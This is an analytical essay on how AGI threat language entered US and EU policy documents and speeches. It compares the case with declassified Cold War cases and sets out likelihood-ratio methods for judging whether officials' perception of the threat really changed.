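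The best evidence of copying is a grammatical error that the bill and the act share. The bill's duties begin with "-ing" forms such as "analyzing" and "developing", except the one on adversaries, which begins with "assess". The corresponding duty in the act also begins with "assess", while every other duty in that list has an "-ing" form. Two people drafting independently are very unlikely to have made the same mistake in the same place.

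The defence act's section on the AGI committee may not have come from S. 2604. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the act on 9 July, 22 days before Rounds introduced S. 2604. If that version already contained the section, S. 2604 was a copy, or both came from the same draft. The section may instead have entered the Senate text later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the Senate took up a substitute with additional provisions in September and considered dozens of amendments before passing its version on 9 October.

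An AGI provision reached the defence bill before the final negotiations. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) quotes an earlier version that defined AGI as having "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The same words appear in S. 2604. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, traces the final provision to section 1626 of the Senate version and section 235 of the House version. Anyone could run a hoop test by comparing section 1626 with the text that the committee approved on 9 July, since both are public. The test would show whether Rounds's bill could have been the source.

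The House may also have supplied the wider term "advanced AI". In August 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, offered an amendment for a Pentagon initiative on "advanced artificial intelligence". The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) defines the term as AGI together with other systems at the frontier of performance. Section 1535 likewise treats AGI as one kind of advanced AI. The amendment would have gone into title II of the act, where section numbers begin with 2, so it could have become section 235. This evidence is weak, because anyone broadening "AGI" might well have chosen "advanced AI".

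Moolenaar offered the amendment exactly two months after his committee's 25 June hearing. The amendment would have required the Pentagon to assess uncontrolled AI and recursive self-improvement, both of which came up at the hearing. The hypothesis that the hearing inspired the amendment passes a hoop test, because the hearing came first. But committee members had met some of the witnesses before they testified, and Moolenaar's staff may have started on the amendment well before June.

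The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation says it "helped shape both House and Senate versions". It was in a position to know, but a lobbying group benefits from appearing influential, and it would probably say much the same whether it had played a minor role or written the text itself. A paper from the group that predated all the bills and listed the same technologies in the same order would be very strong evidence that it supplied the wording. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA* also includes the committee, but under its final name. The institute therefore probably wrote its priorities too late to have inspired the provision, unless one of the earlier versions already used that name.

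We don't know who took AGI out of the committee's name or why, and that is the most interesting link to trace. Leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees negotiated the final text without a conference committee. They released it on 8 December with an explanatory statement, which is the next document to read. The negotiators may have thought AGI too speculative or wanted a name that nobody could mock, and the final text is consistent with both reasons.

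Deleting the definition, whatever the reason, also lets the committee decide for itself what counts as AGI, and therefore whether any adversary is close to achieving it.

The committee may not have done anything yet. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that it existed or had met, though the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either. The act gives it no staff or budget of its own. It has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet just three or four times before its report is due in January 2027. The unclassified part of the report must be public. A search for it should also cover "Super Intelligence Futures", because the Pentagon has been renaming its AI offices.

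Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, followed up on 3 March 2026 by asking Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. His letter, in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), suggests questions for the committee to study. Several resemble duties in Moolenaar's amendment: which Chinese companies and scientists matter most, how the United States could detect secret AI development, and how Chinese researchers and officials see the risks. The two texts share ideas but few phrases, so a text-reuse program would probably not connect them. The same adviser could have helped both offices, or two politicians worried about China could have thought of the same questions independently.

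A similar sequence of events has begun with the next defence act. In March 2026, the advocacy group With Honor asked for the Pentagon's chief AI officer to take on threats from AGI (*FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate*, 2026). In June, a House amendment proposed that the same officer prepare the department for the "national security implications" of AGI (House Rules Committee, 2026). Because the request came first, it may have influenced the amendment. However, With Honor's list also includes House bills that already had numbers, so the group was partly endorsing other people's proposals. It may have learned of the AGI idea from the office that later offered the amendment.

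### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a bipartisan body that advises Congress. On 19 November 2024, it published an annual report with 32 recommendations, as MeriTalk reported. The top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The original Manhattan Project was the American effort that built the first atomic bombs. Headlines soon presented the advice as a decision. For example, The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* attributed the commission's proposal to Congress.

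The commission's published report contains no evidence of a Chinese drive for AGI, as it should if learning of one had led the commission to recommend the programme. That explanation therefore fails a hoop test, although Jacob Helberg, a commission member, told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". The report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes, but it mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. The phrase "neck and neck", which The Decoder quotes from the report, describes the two countries' positions in critical technologies in general, with the lead varying from one technology to another.

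Critics pointed out this gap at once. They added that China's 2017 AI plan aimed to build a one-trillion-yuan industry by 2030, which looks more like ordinary industrial policy than a push for machines that surpass people. They also found basic errors in the report, including references to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3" and a description of the company OpenAI as a "model". These errors suggested to them that nobody with technical knowledge had checked the draft.

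The recommendation also has defenders. Helberg argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. On that view, the United States should want to build AGI first, whether or not China is trying to build it. Others objected that muddled product names don't affect how much AGI would matter, and that a 2017 plan reveals little about what Beijing wanted in 2024. If China's leaders had decided to race for AGI, they might well have kept the decision secret.

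The critics replied that a commission set up to study China had printed no evidence of a race, and that this was itself informative. On Helberg's statement, the critics have the stronger case. The evidence could be classified, so failing the hoop test doesn't rule out that the commissioners had seen some, but outsiders can't credit them with evidence they haven't shown. Helberg's more general argument is unaffected because it doesn't depend on China's plans, though it needs its own evidence that a government programme could produce AGI safely.

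Sixteen months later, the question was still open even for Senator Banks, who saw China as a rival. In his letter, he asked whether Chinese leaders were aiming for AI that rapidly improves itself, and how the United States would detect it. That same month, With Honor wanted the Pentagon's annual report on China's military to start assessing progress towards AGI.

Some readers suspected that the phrase showed the influence of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose long essay on AGI and national security had circulated widely that summer. The dates fit, so the suspicion passes a hoop test. But the shared comparison with the Manhattan Project is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, because people have compared so many large government projects with it. A citation, a staff memo or a record of the commissioners discussing the essay would be much stronger evidence, but none has surfaced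 publicly, so the commission's reasons for choosing the comparison remain unclear.

The report's wording may help to trace where the recommendation went next. According to MeriTalk, the report describes AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Another copy of the sentence has "surpass", which makes more sense. If a later speech or bill said AGI would "usurp" human minds, the word very probably came from this report, directly or through someone who quoted it. Odd words, like grammatical slips, are useful to a researcher because few people would arrive at them independently.

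No such match has turned up in the texts discussed here, though the idea itself may have spread. Axios (2025) described the report as a roadmap for Congress when it interviewed two of the commissioners in February 2025. That June, Torres invoked the Manhattan Project at the China committee's hearing. Moolenaar's amendment directed the Pentagon to assess the potential of a "hypothetical centralized, highly secure" project of its own to develop advanced AI. This is close to what the commission wanted, but Moolenaar asked for a study rather than a programme and didn't mention the Manhattan Project. Text-reuse software would find no match, and a reader can't tell whether he adapted the recommendation or reached the idea independently.

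Reuters noted on the day of publication that the commission had given no specific investment strategies (Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). That makes the recommendation easy to issue and for others to repeat.

### The Commission president's forecast

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Union's annual budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She said the expectation was now "already next year". These remarks give a very short timeline but contain none of the usual search terms.

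She had said something similar three months earlier in Paris, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*. She said then that "some" expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, whereas in May she said "we" did. Under the codebook for timeline claims, the February sentence therefore counts as a report of other people's view and the May sentence as an assertion. The published text of the Paris speech carries the standard note "Check against delivery", so a careful researcher would watch the recording before relying on the pronoun.

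Unusually, there is some evidence of where the forecast came from. Critics obtained a disclosure from the Commission after what they called a lengthy process. By their account, it showed that von der Leyen had relied on statements by the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and OpenAI (Sam Altman). In their open letter, which the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reprints, the critics dismissed these statements as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology".

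The Irish Council for Civil Liberties published the letter, signed by 73 scientists, on 10 November 2025 (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later, more than 200 had signed, according to two of the critics (Shrishak and Birhane, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, 2025). The signatories asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, evaluate companies' marketing claims diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). The Irish group also warned that relying on technology executives could weaken the Commission's ability to regulate their companies, and that baseless hype was feeding a speculative bubble (The National, 2025).

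The scientists have a strong point about procedure. The three men run companies that gain from high expectations of AI, and an institution that regulates such companies should seek a second opinion before its president adopts their forecast as her own. But the origin of a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. Executives can see unreleased models that outside scientists can't, so their forecasts contain some information as well as salesmanship. "Approach human reasoning" is also so vague that people could still disagree at the end of the year about whether it had happened.

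The claim became stronger as others repeated it. MLex summarized von der Leyen as saying that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning, when her word was "approach". Shrishak and Birhane wrote that she had echoed speculation about "AGI" and "superintelligence", terms that the budget passage doesn't contain. Anyone who coded the forecast from this coverage would overstate her prediction.

The disclosure is nearly conclusive evidence of a link between the executives and the speech, if the critics describe it accurately. It would be stronger if it showed what the speechwriters had in front of them in May, because staff who have to justify a sentence months later may look for sources that support it, whether or not anyone used them at the time. Von der Leyen was already reporting a one-year forecast in her February speech, so whatever first gave her the idea must be older than that speech. If every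 statement in the disclosure dates from March or later, the Commission has named sources that agree with the forecast but not the forecast's origin.

Nobody outside the Commission has shown how "some expect" became "we expect". A speechwriter could have shortened the sentence without thinking about it, or von der Leyen could have become convinced between February and May. The change also suited her argument that the EU needed a budget able to respond fast because no one could foresee where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle. A draft of the May speech with her advisers' comments could show which explanation is right, particularly if one of them had asked who "we" referred to.

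## What earlier threat language shows once private records are open

The drafts that might explain von der Leyen's change of pronoun are still private, as are most records of what officials think about AGI. Governments have opened their files on some earlier threats, so researchers can compare what officials said in public with what they told each other.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the first satellite, Sputnik, that October. Over the next three years many American politicians, military officers and journalists warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, a difference they called the "missile gap". Senator John F. Kennedy gave a speech about it in August 1958 and campaigned on it in 1960. The columnist Joseph Alsop predicted well over a thousand Soviet missiles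 by 1963, against 130 American ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

The American intelligence agencies meanwhile gave the president a series of secret joint estimates:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force | When |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 10 prototypes | between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | 100, then 500 | 1960, then 1961 or 1962 |
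| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers | mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 50–200, depending on the agency | mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | at that time |

The figures of 100 and 500 in the August 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could produce if the country's leaders chose to. People who repeated the figures in public often left out that condition, much as senators dropped Altman's caveat about curing cancer.

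Analysts lowered their estimates of the Soviet ICBM force as they obtained more photographs. American U-2 planes had found no large deployment, but they had covered only part of the country, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960. That August a Corona satellite returned its first film, which showed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 analysts had seen enough of the likely launch areas to rule out a large hidden force. Even their new estimate was too high, since by most later accounts the Soviet Union had only four operational launchers. The missile gap favoured the United States, which already had dozens of ICBMs.

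The people involved held quite different beliefs about the missile gap. Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, but he wouldn't reveal the U-2 flights that gave him reason to. Air Force intelligence, whose service stood to gain most from a larger missile force, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles. It dissented even from the September 1961 estimate, with a figure of about 50. The Army and Navy gave the lowest estimates in August 1960 and came closest to the truth, but they also competed with the Air Force for money.

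His boasts were therefore deliberate deception. The Air Force's claims look more like sincere error, because its officers defended them in secret as well as in public. That evidence isn't conclusive, because secret estimates could also influence budgets, which gave officers who wanted more missiles a motive to exaggerate to the president too.

Kennedy is the hardest to classify as sincere or political. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, briefed him in July 1960, and historians disagree about how much that briefing should have made him doubt the missile gap. In a White House meeting recorded in December 1962, Kennedy called the gap a myth that he had helped to spread, and described himself as patriotic and misguided. The remark is consistent with a sincere mistake, but he had gained politically from the claim, and people would rather call themselves misguided than dishonest. He may well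 have believed in the gap and also found it useful.

### What moved the White House over Berlin

While Americans were still arguing about his missiles, Khrushchev issued ultimatums in November 1958 and June 1961 demanding that the Western allies leave West Berlin. The White House had to judge whether he would use force. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) uses more than 18,000 declassified documents to examine which Soviet signals affected that judgement.

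Katagiri and Min expected private statements to carry more weight than public ones. Officials have far more to read than they can absorb, and they can easily miss the intended message in a public statement because it addresses several audiences at once, whereas a private message addresses only one. Theories of crisis bargaining usually give more weight to public statements, because a leader who backs down from a public threat loses face.

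Their April 2018 preprint describes the data in detail:

- 10,715 translated public statements and broadcasts
- 3,977 State Department documents, mostly cables reporting what Soviet officials said in private
- 3,726 White House documents on Berlin
- 91 hostile actions, which they identified from *New York Times* articles

The researchers split the documents into 300-word segments and hand-coded about 1,900 of them for Soviet willingness to use force or, in the White House papers, for whether officials perceived such willingness. They then trained a program on the coded segments and applied it to the other 35,000 or so. They tested whether weeks with more threats or hostile actions also had more White House documents expressing concern.

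Material actions had the largest effect, followed by private statements and then public ones. In the preprint's main models, which count only statements by high-ranking Soviet officials, one hostile action eventually added about a third of a White House document. A private threat added between an eighth and a fifth. The effect of a public threat was too small to distinguish from zero. Public statements also varied more in how threatening they were, as Katagiri and Min had predicted.

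The measured effect of actions may partly reflect routine paperwork. In 81 of the 91 actions, Soviet or East German forces stopped or detained military convoys and transports. Officials in Washington have to write a memo about a stopped convoy, and the memo may mention Soviet resolve even if nobody's opinion of it has changed. The study also assumes that when threats and concern rise in the same week, the threats helped cause the concern. The results largely held when the signals were lagged by a week.

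The study shows that the White House reacted more to actions than to words, but not that actions were a better guide to what Khrushchev would do. Katagiri and Min also describe an action that failed as a signal. On 24 October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show resolve. Soviet leaders were puzzled, and many concluded that Nixon wanted to distract the public from the Watergate scandal.

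### Leaders and analysts look at different evidence

Counting all White House documents together treats the White House as if everyone there judged threats the same way. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, argues that leaders and intelligence services find different indicators credible. Leaders often interpret an adversary through their own theories, expectations and needs, and give special weight to vivid information, which is personal and emotionally involving. Intelligence analysts concentrate on indicators such as military capability, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with her. Leaders rely heavily on personal meetings with their counterparts and often ignore their own experts' evaluations.

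Yarhi-Milo calls this the selective attention thesis and tests it against two rivals. Under the behaviour thesis, observers judge intentions by actions that don't concern weapons, such as withdrawing from a foreign military intervention. Under the capabilities thesis, they judge by military power. She examined British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, the Carter administration's assessments of the Soviet Union as détente collapsed, and the Reagan administration's at the end of the Cold War. According to a summary of *In the Eye of the Beholder*, some 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports strongly supported selective attention and gave mixed support to its rivals.

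Her finding that leaders sometimes ignore costly signals seems to conflict with the Berlin study, in which actions mattered most. The two are easier to reconcile if actions influence leaders because they are vivid. A wall across a city, for example, is both costly and vivid. Katagiri and Min, citing her work, also expected visible, vivid signals to stand out from the noise. The studies also differ in subject. The Berlin study concerns resolve in a crisis, which can change within a week, while hers concerns long-term intentions, which usually change more slowly.

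If she is right, anyone who claims that "the government" became more alarmed needs to specify who in it did. Suppose a president returns from a summit convinced that a rival wants peace, while his intelligence agencies count the same number of missiles as before and report no change. A researcher would find that the perceived threat fell if she read only his speeches, but not if she read only the intelligence assessments. If she used the speeches for one year and the assessments for the next, she would find a trend that came entirely from her choice of documents. Even the intelligence agencies could disagree with each other, and in August 1960 their missile estimates for the same force differed by a factor of four.

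The finding also makes it more important to trace private contact. A vivid demonstration may have changed a leader's mind when a long report did not, but researchers are more likely to find the report.

### An alarm that lasted 25 years

"Cyber Pearl Harbor" compares a future computer attack with Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941. Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton traced the phrase through American debate in *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019). Its meaning hardly changed from 1991 to 2016. Speakers used it for an attack on critical infrastructure with catastrophic physical effects, and they always presented the attack as imminent.

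Government officials did the most to spread these fears, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically. The claims were often vague about who would attack and often lacked evidence. The phrase would therefore have scored well on uptake by officials and persistence over time, two measures an analyst might use for AGI language. Neither measure shows whether the officials had good grounds for alarm.

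The missile gap claim collapsed after four years because it included a number and a date that photographs could contradict. Warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor included neither, so a year without such an attack didn't contradict them, and officials could repeat them indefinitely. A timeline claim about AGI is easier to test if it includes a year and a definition, although the speaker can still change the year.

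Russia's attack during the 2016 presidential election didn't resemble the Pearl Harbor scenario. Many people have since argued that the analogy had focused the United States on the wrong threats. Lawson and Middleton (2019), in *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor*, expect the next attack to begin with an innocent-looking email and then unfold differently from the scenarios. In their account, a phrase can keep attention on a real area of danger while misdescribing the danger itself.

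The officials may have been sincere throughout, since real fear, habit and a wish for larger budgets could each explain the long use of a phrase about equally well.

### A threat index made from newspapers

Private records take so long to open that researchers have tried to measure perceived threats from public texts instead. Trubowitz and Watanabe (2021), in *The geopolitical threat index*, used *New York Times* news summaries from 1861 to 2017 to measure how American elites assessed foreign threats. In their semi-supervised models, the researcher provides a little guidance, such as a short list of typical words, and the program learns the rest from patterns in the texts. The result shows how threatening the news made each country seem in a given period.

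To validate the index, they compared its high and low periods with those that historians identify as dangerous or calm for the United States, and checked whether it picked out the countries that had posed a threat at different times. It passed both tests. They also compared it with older indicators based on material capability and state behaviour, which measure the conditions for a threat more than anyone's view of it.

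These tests are good at catching an index that measures the wrong thing altogether, but they would probably not catch an error like the missile gap. Historians regard the late 1950s as a dangerous period and the Soviet Union as the main threat, and a newspaper index that matched this view would be correct about both. But the newspapers' specific fear, that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, was false. An index can therefore validly measure published concern and still give little idea of whether the concern was justified, or whether Eisenhower shared it.

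In *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, Caldara and Iacoviello (2022) built a news-based index of wars, terrorism and international tension. To check how well the automatic count matches the meaning of the text, they had people audit about 7,000 articles and scored newspaper front pages by hand. Their index also rises before investment and employment fall, which links it to events outside the newspapers. An AGI index would need both a human audit and a comparison with outside data, because historians haven't yet divided the 2020s into periods of high and low threat.

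### Which signs held up

In the missile gap, the best guide to what the intelligence agencies believed was how their estimates changed with new evidence. They sharply cut their figures for the Soviet missile force when reconnaissance photographs arrived. Those cuts are hard to explain as a bid for attention or money, since the estimate was secret and a smaller Soviet force weakened the case for more spending.

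Public statements could also be informative when they hurt the speaker's own side. On 6 February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's new defence secretary, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no missile gap. This embarrassed Kennedy, who had just campaigned on one, and the White House quickly played it down. McNamara had nothing obvious to gain from saying this, so it was much better evidence of what he believed than another warning would have been.

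Costly actions were a less reliable guide to what officials believed than the Berlin study might suggest. Kennedy's administration expanded the American missile force in 1961 and kept expanding it, eventually to 1,000 Minuteman missiles, even after its own agencies concluded in the September estimate that the large Soviet lead didn't exist. An outsider who judged perception by spending would have wrongly concluded that Washington still feared such a lead. Congress and the Air Force wanted the missiles, and programmes that had started were hard to cut. Spending shows that somebody thought a programme was worth the money, but the reason may not be the one officials first gave.

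### Where the comparison with AGI fails

Counting launchers could settle the dispute over the missile gap, because launchers were large objects in fixed places and the rival agencies agreed on what they were counting even when they disagreed about the number. AGI has no comparable unit to count. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing, and two analysts with full access to the same model could still disagree about whether it counts as AGI. Officials may therefore hold very different beliefs for years without anyone being able to show that one of them is wrong.

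The historical cases are also about judging another state's weapons or intentions. Some officials who worry about AGI fear an American company's system as much as a Chinese one, or fear that nobody will be able to control AGI. Research on how leaders read a rival's threats is of little help in understanding these fears.

The records may take decades to open. Katagiri and Min had a nearly complete archive, which included a memo on the logistics of an American first strike. Fewer than 1% of its documents had passages removed. But the government released many of the most sensitive Berlin papers only in 2011, 50 years after the wall went up. At that pace, comparable papers from 2026 would appear in 2076. Some of the most important records may never appear, because AI companies hold much of the private evidence of what their systems can do and have no general duty to open their archives.

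## Testing whether threat perception changed

An analyst would have to wait until 2076 to learn from officials' papers what they think about AGI today. In the meantime, she can list the possible explanations for a rise in AGI language, work out what officials would do if each were true, and compare that with what they do.

### Five explanations and their predictions

Suppose that officials say "AGI" and "superintelligence" three times as often as they did two years ago. At least five explanations would fit:

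1. Officials came to see AGI as a greater or nearer danger, and talk about it for that reason.
2. The words serve another aim, such as winning money for a district or attacking the other party.
3. Officials are complying with a prescribed label, as executive agencies must under Executive Order 14434.
4. Witnesses and advocates supply the words, and officials repeat them.
5. Real incidents drive both the words and the concern.

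The last explanation is awkward because it includes real concern. The attack on Hugging Face might have made a senator worry more about hacking without changing her estimate of the danger from AGI. If the attack also convinced her that AGI was near, the first and last explanations would both be true. Officials' reasons can also differ, so the test works best on one person or office at a time.

| Evidence | Perception changed | Another aim | Prescribed label | Supplied words | Incidents drive both |
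|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private statements | the same worry, in more detail | little worry about AGI | the old word, or jokes about the new one | a vague grasp of the term | worry about the latest incident |
| Consistency across audiences | the same claim to everyone | the claim changes with the audience | the label appears only in official settings | the wording matches the supplier's | the claim rises everywhere after an incident, then fades |
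| Questions asked of agencies | when AGI might arrive, who could control it | whatever helps the other aim | the usual questions, relabelled | the supplier's questions, with no follow-up | what happened, and whether it could happen again |
| Intelligence tasking | new work on AGI projects or loss of control | requests made mainly for publicity | existing work, relabelled | one request that an advocate drafted | work on hackers and their tools |
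| Budgets | money for AGI-specific work, at the expense of something else | money for the other aim | the same sums under new names | little change | money for cyber defence |
| Votes | support for AGI measures, even against the party | votes that follow the other aim | no change | votes that follow the party | support for narrow fixes while the news is fresh |
| When the claim is costly | the official keeps making it | the official drops it | the label goes when the order does | the official drops it | the official keeps it while the incident is fresh |

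Intelligence tasking means directing the intelligence agencies to collect or analyse information on a subject.

The content of an action is often better evidence of its cause than the fact that it happened. For example, a senator might question agencies more often because her view of AGI has changed or because of a recent hack. Asking when a rival could automate AI research would suggest a changed view of AGI, while asking how the intruders got in would suggest a response to the hack.

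Borrowed wording is easiest to recognise when the original phrasing is distinctive. For example, Beall (2025) described two races in his remarks for the June 2025 hearing, one commercial and one towards superintelligence. A member who later spoke of "two races" but could describe only the commercial one would probably have picked up the phrase without the worry about superintelligence.

A speaker risks more by making a claim that also applies to their own side. Transformer quoted Krishnamoorthi as saying at the same hearing that AI shouldn't be released until it was known to be safe, "[w]hether it's American AI or Chinese AI". Someone using AGI only to attack China would have had no need to include American companies. Still, this was only a statement, and he risked little by making it.

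### An inference with likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. Here the analyst compares "her perception of AGI changed" with "it didn't", which covers all the other explanations together. In this illustration, every number is invented and the evidence concerns one senator:

| Evidence | Probability if her perception changed | Probability if it didn't | Likelihood ratio |
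|---|---|---|---|
| She uses "AGI" in a speech | 55% | 50% | 1.1 |
| She requests an intelligence estimate on AGI | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| She votes against a related measure | 20% | 40% | 0.5 |

Before looking at this evidence, the analyst thinks the odds that the senator's perception changed are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. She multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

(1/3) × 1.1 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.55

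probability = 0.55 / (1 + 0.55) ≈ 35%

The speech raises the probability that the senator's threat perception changed from 25% to only 27%, because senators who haven't changed their minds also say "AGI" about half the time. The request raises it to 52%, and the vote lowers it to 35%. For an agency official who writes "Super Intelligence" after 29 September 2026, the likelihood ratio would be almost exactly 1, because the order requires the words whatever she believes.

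Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether her perception changed, but they often aren't. For example, an advocacy group might have drafted both the speech and the request. If she was willing to read the group's speech, she was also more likely to sign its request, even if her views hadn't changed. The probability that she would make the request without a change in perception might then be 20% instead of 10%, which lowers its ratio to 1.5. The result falls to 22%, below the analyst's starting probability.

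Repetition causes the same problem. Treating ten speeches with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each as independent would multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and raise the probability from 25% to 46%. If all ten came from one page of talking points, they provide little more evidence than one speech, and the probability should be close to 27%.

The result also depends heavily on the numbers the analyst chose:

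| Change to the illustration | Probability that her perception changed |
|---|---|
| none | 35% |
| the request has a ratio of 6 | 52% |
| the vote has a ratio of 0.9, because party leaders demanded it | 50% |
| the vote has a ratio of 0.2, because she defied her party to cast it | 18% |
| the odds start at 1 to 1 | 62% |
| the odds start at 1 to 9 | 15% |

Reporting "35%" alone would imply far more precision than the method has. The method is more useful for identifying the source of a disagreement. Two analysts who reach 18% and 50% from the same evidence may find that they differ only about why the senator voted as she did, which they can investigate. They should write down their ratios before they see the evidence.

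### The accord and the dialogue

A costly action is one that uses up money, authority or political support, so it is stronger evidence of belief than words are. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 required very little of these from the administration. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the one-page accord as voluntary. Companies that develop frontier models are to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) notes that nobody can enforce it in court.

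A government might sign a weak accord as a quick first step because it feared AGI, or to calm voters without regulating anyone. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the preference for working with companies over regulating them. The accord therefore fitted a policy the administration already had, and its likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

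The accord's content points more towards concern about incidents than about AGI. Its controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into systems, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. They also cover "alignment", which here means whether a model does what its developers intend. Alignment matters a great deal to people who worry about AGI, but after the summer's attacks it would also matter to anyone worried about hacking.

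The American name for the US–China dialogue is also poor evidence that threat perception changed. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune. The two governments had agreed to the same talks but named them differently.

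Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*, a Romanian report that draws on The Verge, quotes a post Trump made on the morning of the meeting. He said that superintelligence would be a major topic, but that he wanted to leave it exactly as it was, and that this was China's position too. Someone alarmed about AGI would be unlikely to enter talks hoping that nothing would change, unless he thought any agreement would help China more. Agreeing to talk at all is slight evidence of alarm. A shared list of dangerous capabilities or an agreement on inspections would be better evidence, because each side would have to give something up.

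Carter reported that the members of the "Super Intelligence Force" include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, so it takes up more of senior officials' attention. But the concerns raised by its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, are mostly familiar. After prosecutors alleged in October that an OpenAI engineer had hidden a recording device in an office, Clayton said the case showed why winning the "global super intelligence race" mattered. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he told CNBC that AI "amplifies" existing cybersecurity risks. Replacing "super intelligence" with "AI" in these remarks would not change their meaning.

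### Large sums and what they are for

The most expensive item in the Pentagon's AI plans may be unrelated to AGI. For fiscal year 2027, the department requested about $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems such as drones. That is about 244 times the $225 million the group had the year before. The Cipher Brief reported that Senator Joni Ernst gave both figures at a hearing on 19 May 2026.

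Ernst asked whether the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons was keeping up. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that it needed updating, but for reasons that don't depend on AGI. He cited what adversaries could now do and what the department had learned in Iran. He wanted machines that could find mines in the Strait of Hormuz, and space-based interceptors that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in its first 90 seconds of flight.

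The high cost of the request would not by itself make it informative about officials' views of AGI. An official who expected AGI by 2030 might want more drones, but so might one who thought AGI was nonsense and had watched the war with Iran. If both are equally likely to ask for the money, the likelihood ratio is 1, however large the request. A $5 million line for classified tests of loss of control, which Beall had urged, would be 11,000 times smaller but much better evidence, because few officials would ask for it unless they took the danger seriously.

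The same is true of the $29.5 billion that the Pentagon requested for AI supercomputers and secure data centres. Computing power is at least something an AGI project would need, but the official who defended the request said government-owned infrastructure would "maximize federal buying power" (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). Both figures are also requests, so they are better evidence about the department than about Congress.

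### Actions that cost the government something

The government's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 is better evidence that it was afraid, though probably not of AGI. On 12 June it forced the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 30 June it had lifted the controls. That day CIA director John Ratcliffe compared advanced AI with nuclear weapons at a technology conference in Washington, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Giám đốc CIA ví AI tiên tiến như "vũ khí hạt nhân"*, a Vietnamese report based on AFP and Reuters.

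The restrictions also hurt the government. The National Security Agency lost access to Mythos, which its analysts had been using to find weaknesses in classified networks, according to *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?*, an opinion piece in The Bulwark. The piece treats the episode as part of a feud that was "more political than technical". There was certainly a feud, since the Pentagon had already named Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over how the military could use its models.

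The government's treatment of OpenAI, a company it wasn't fighting, helps separate fear from the feud with Anthropic. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that in late June OpenAI followed a government request to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. The feud alone would not have given officials a reason to restrict OpenAI's model too. However, they compelled Anthropic, while they made only a request of OpenAI. Most likely, officials were worried about what the new models could already do, and the feud made them harsher towards Anthropic.

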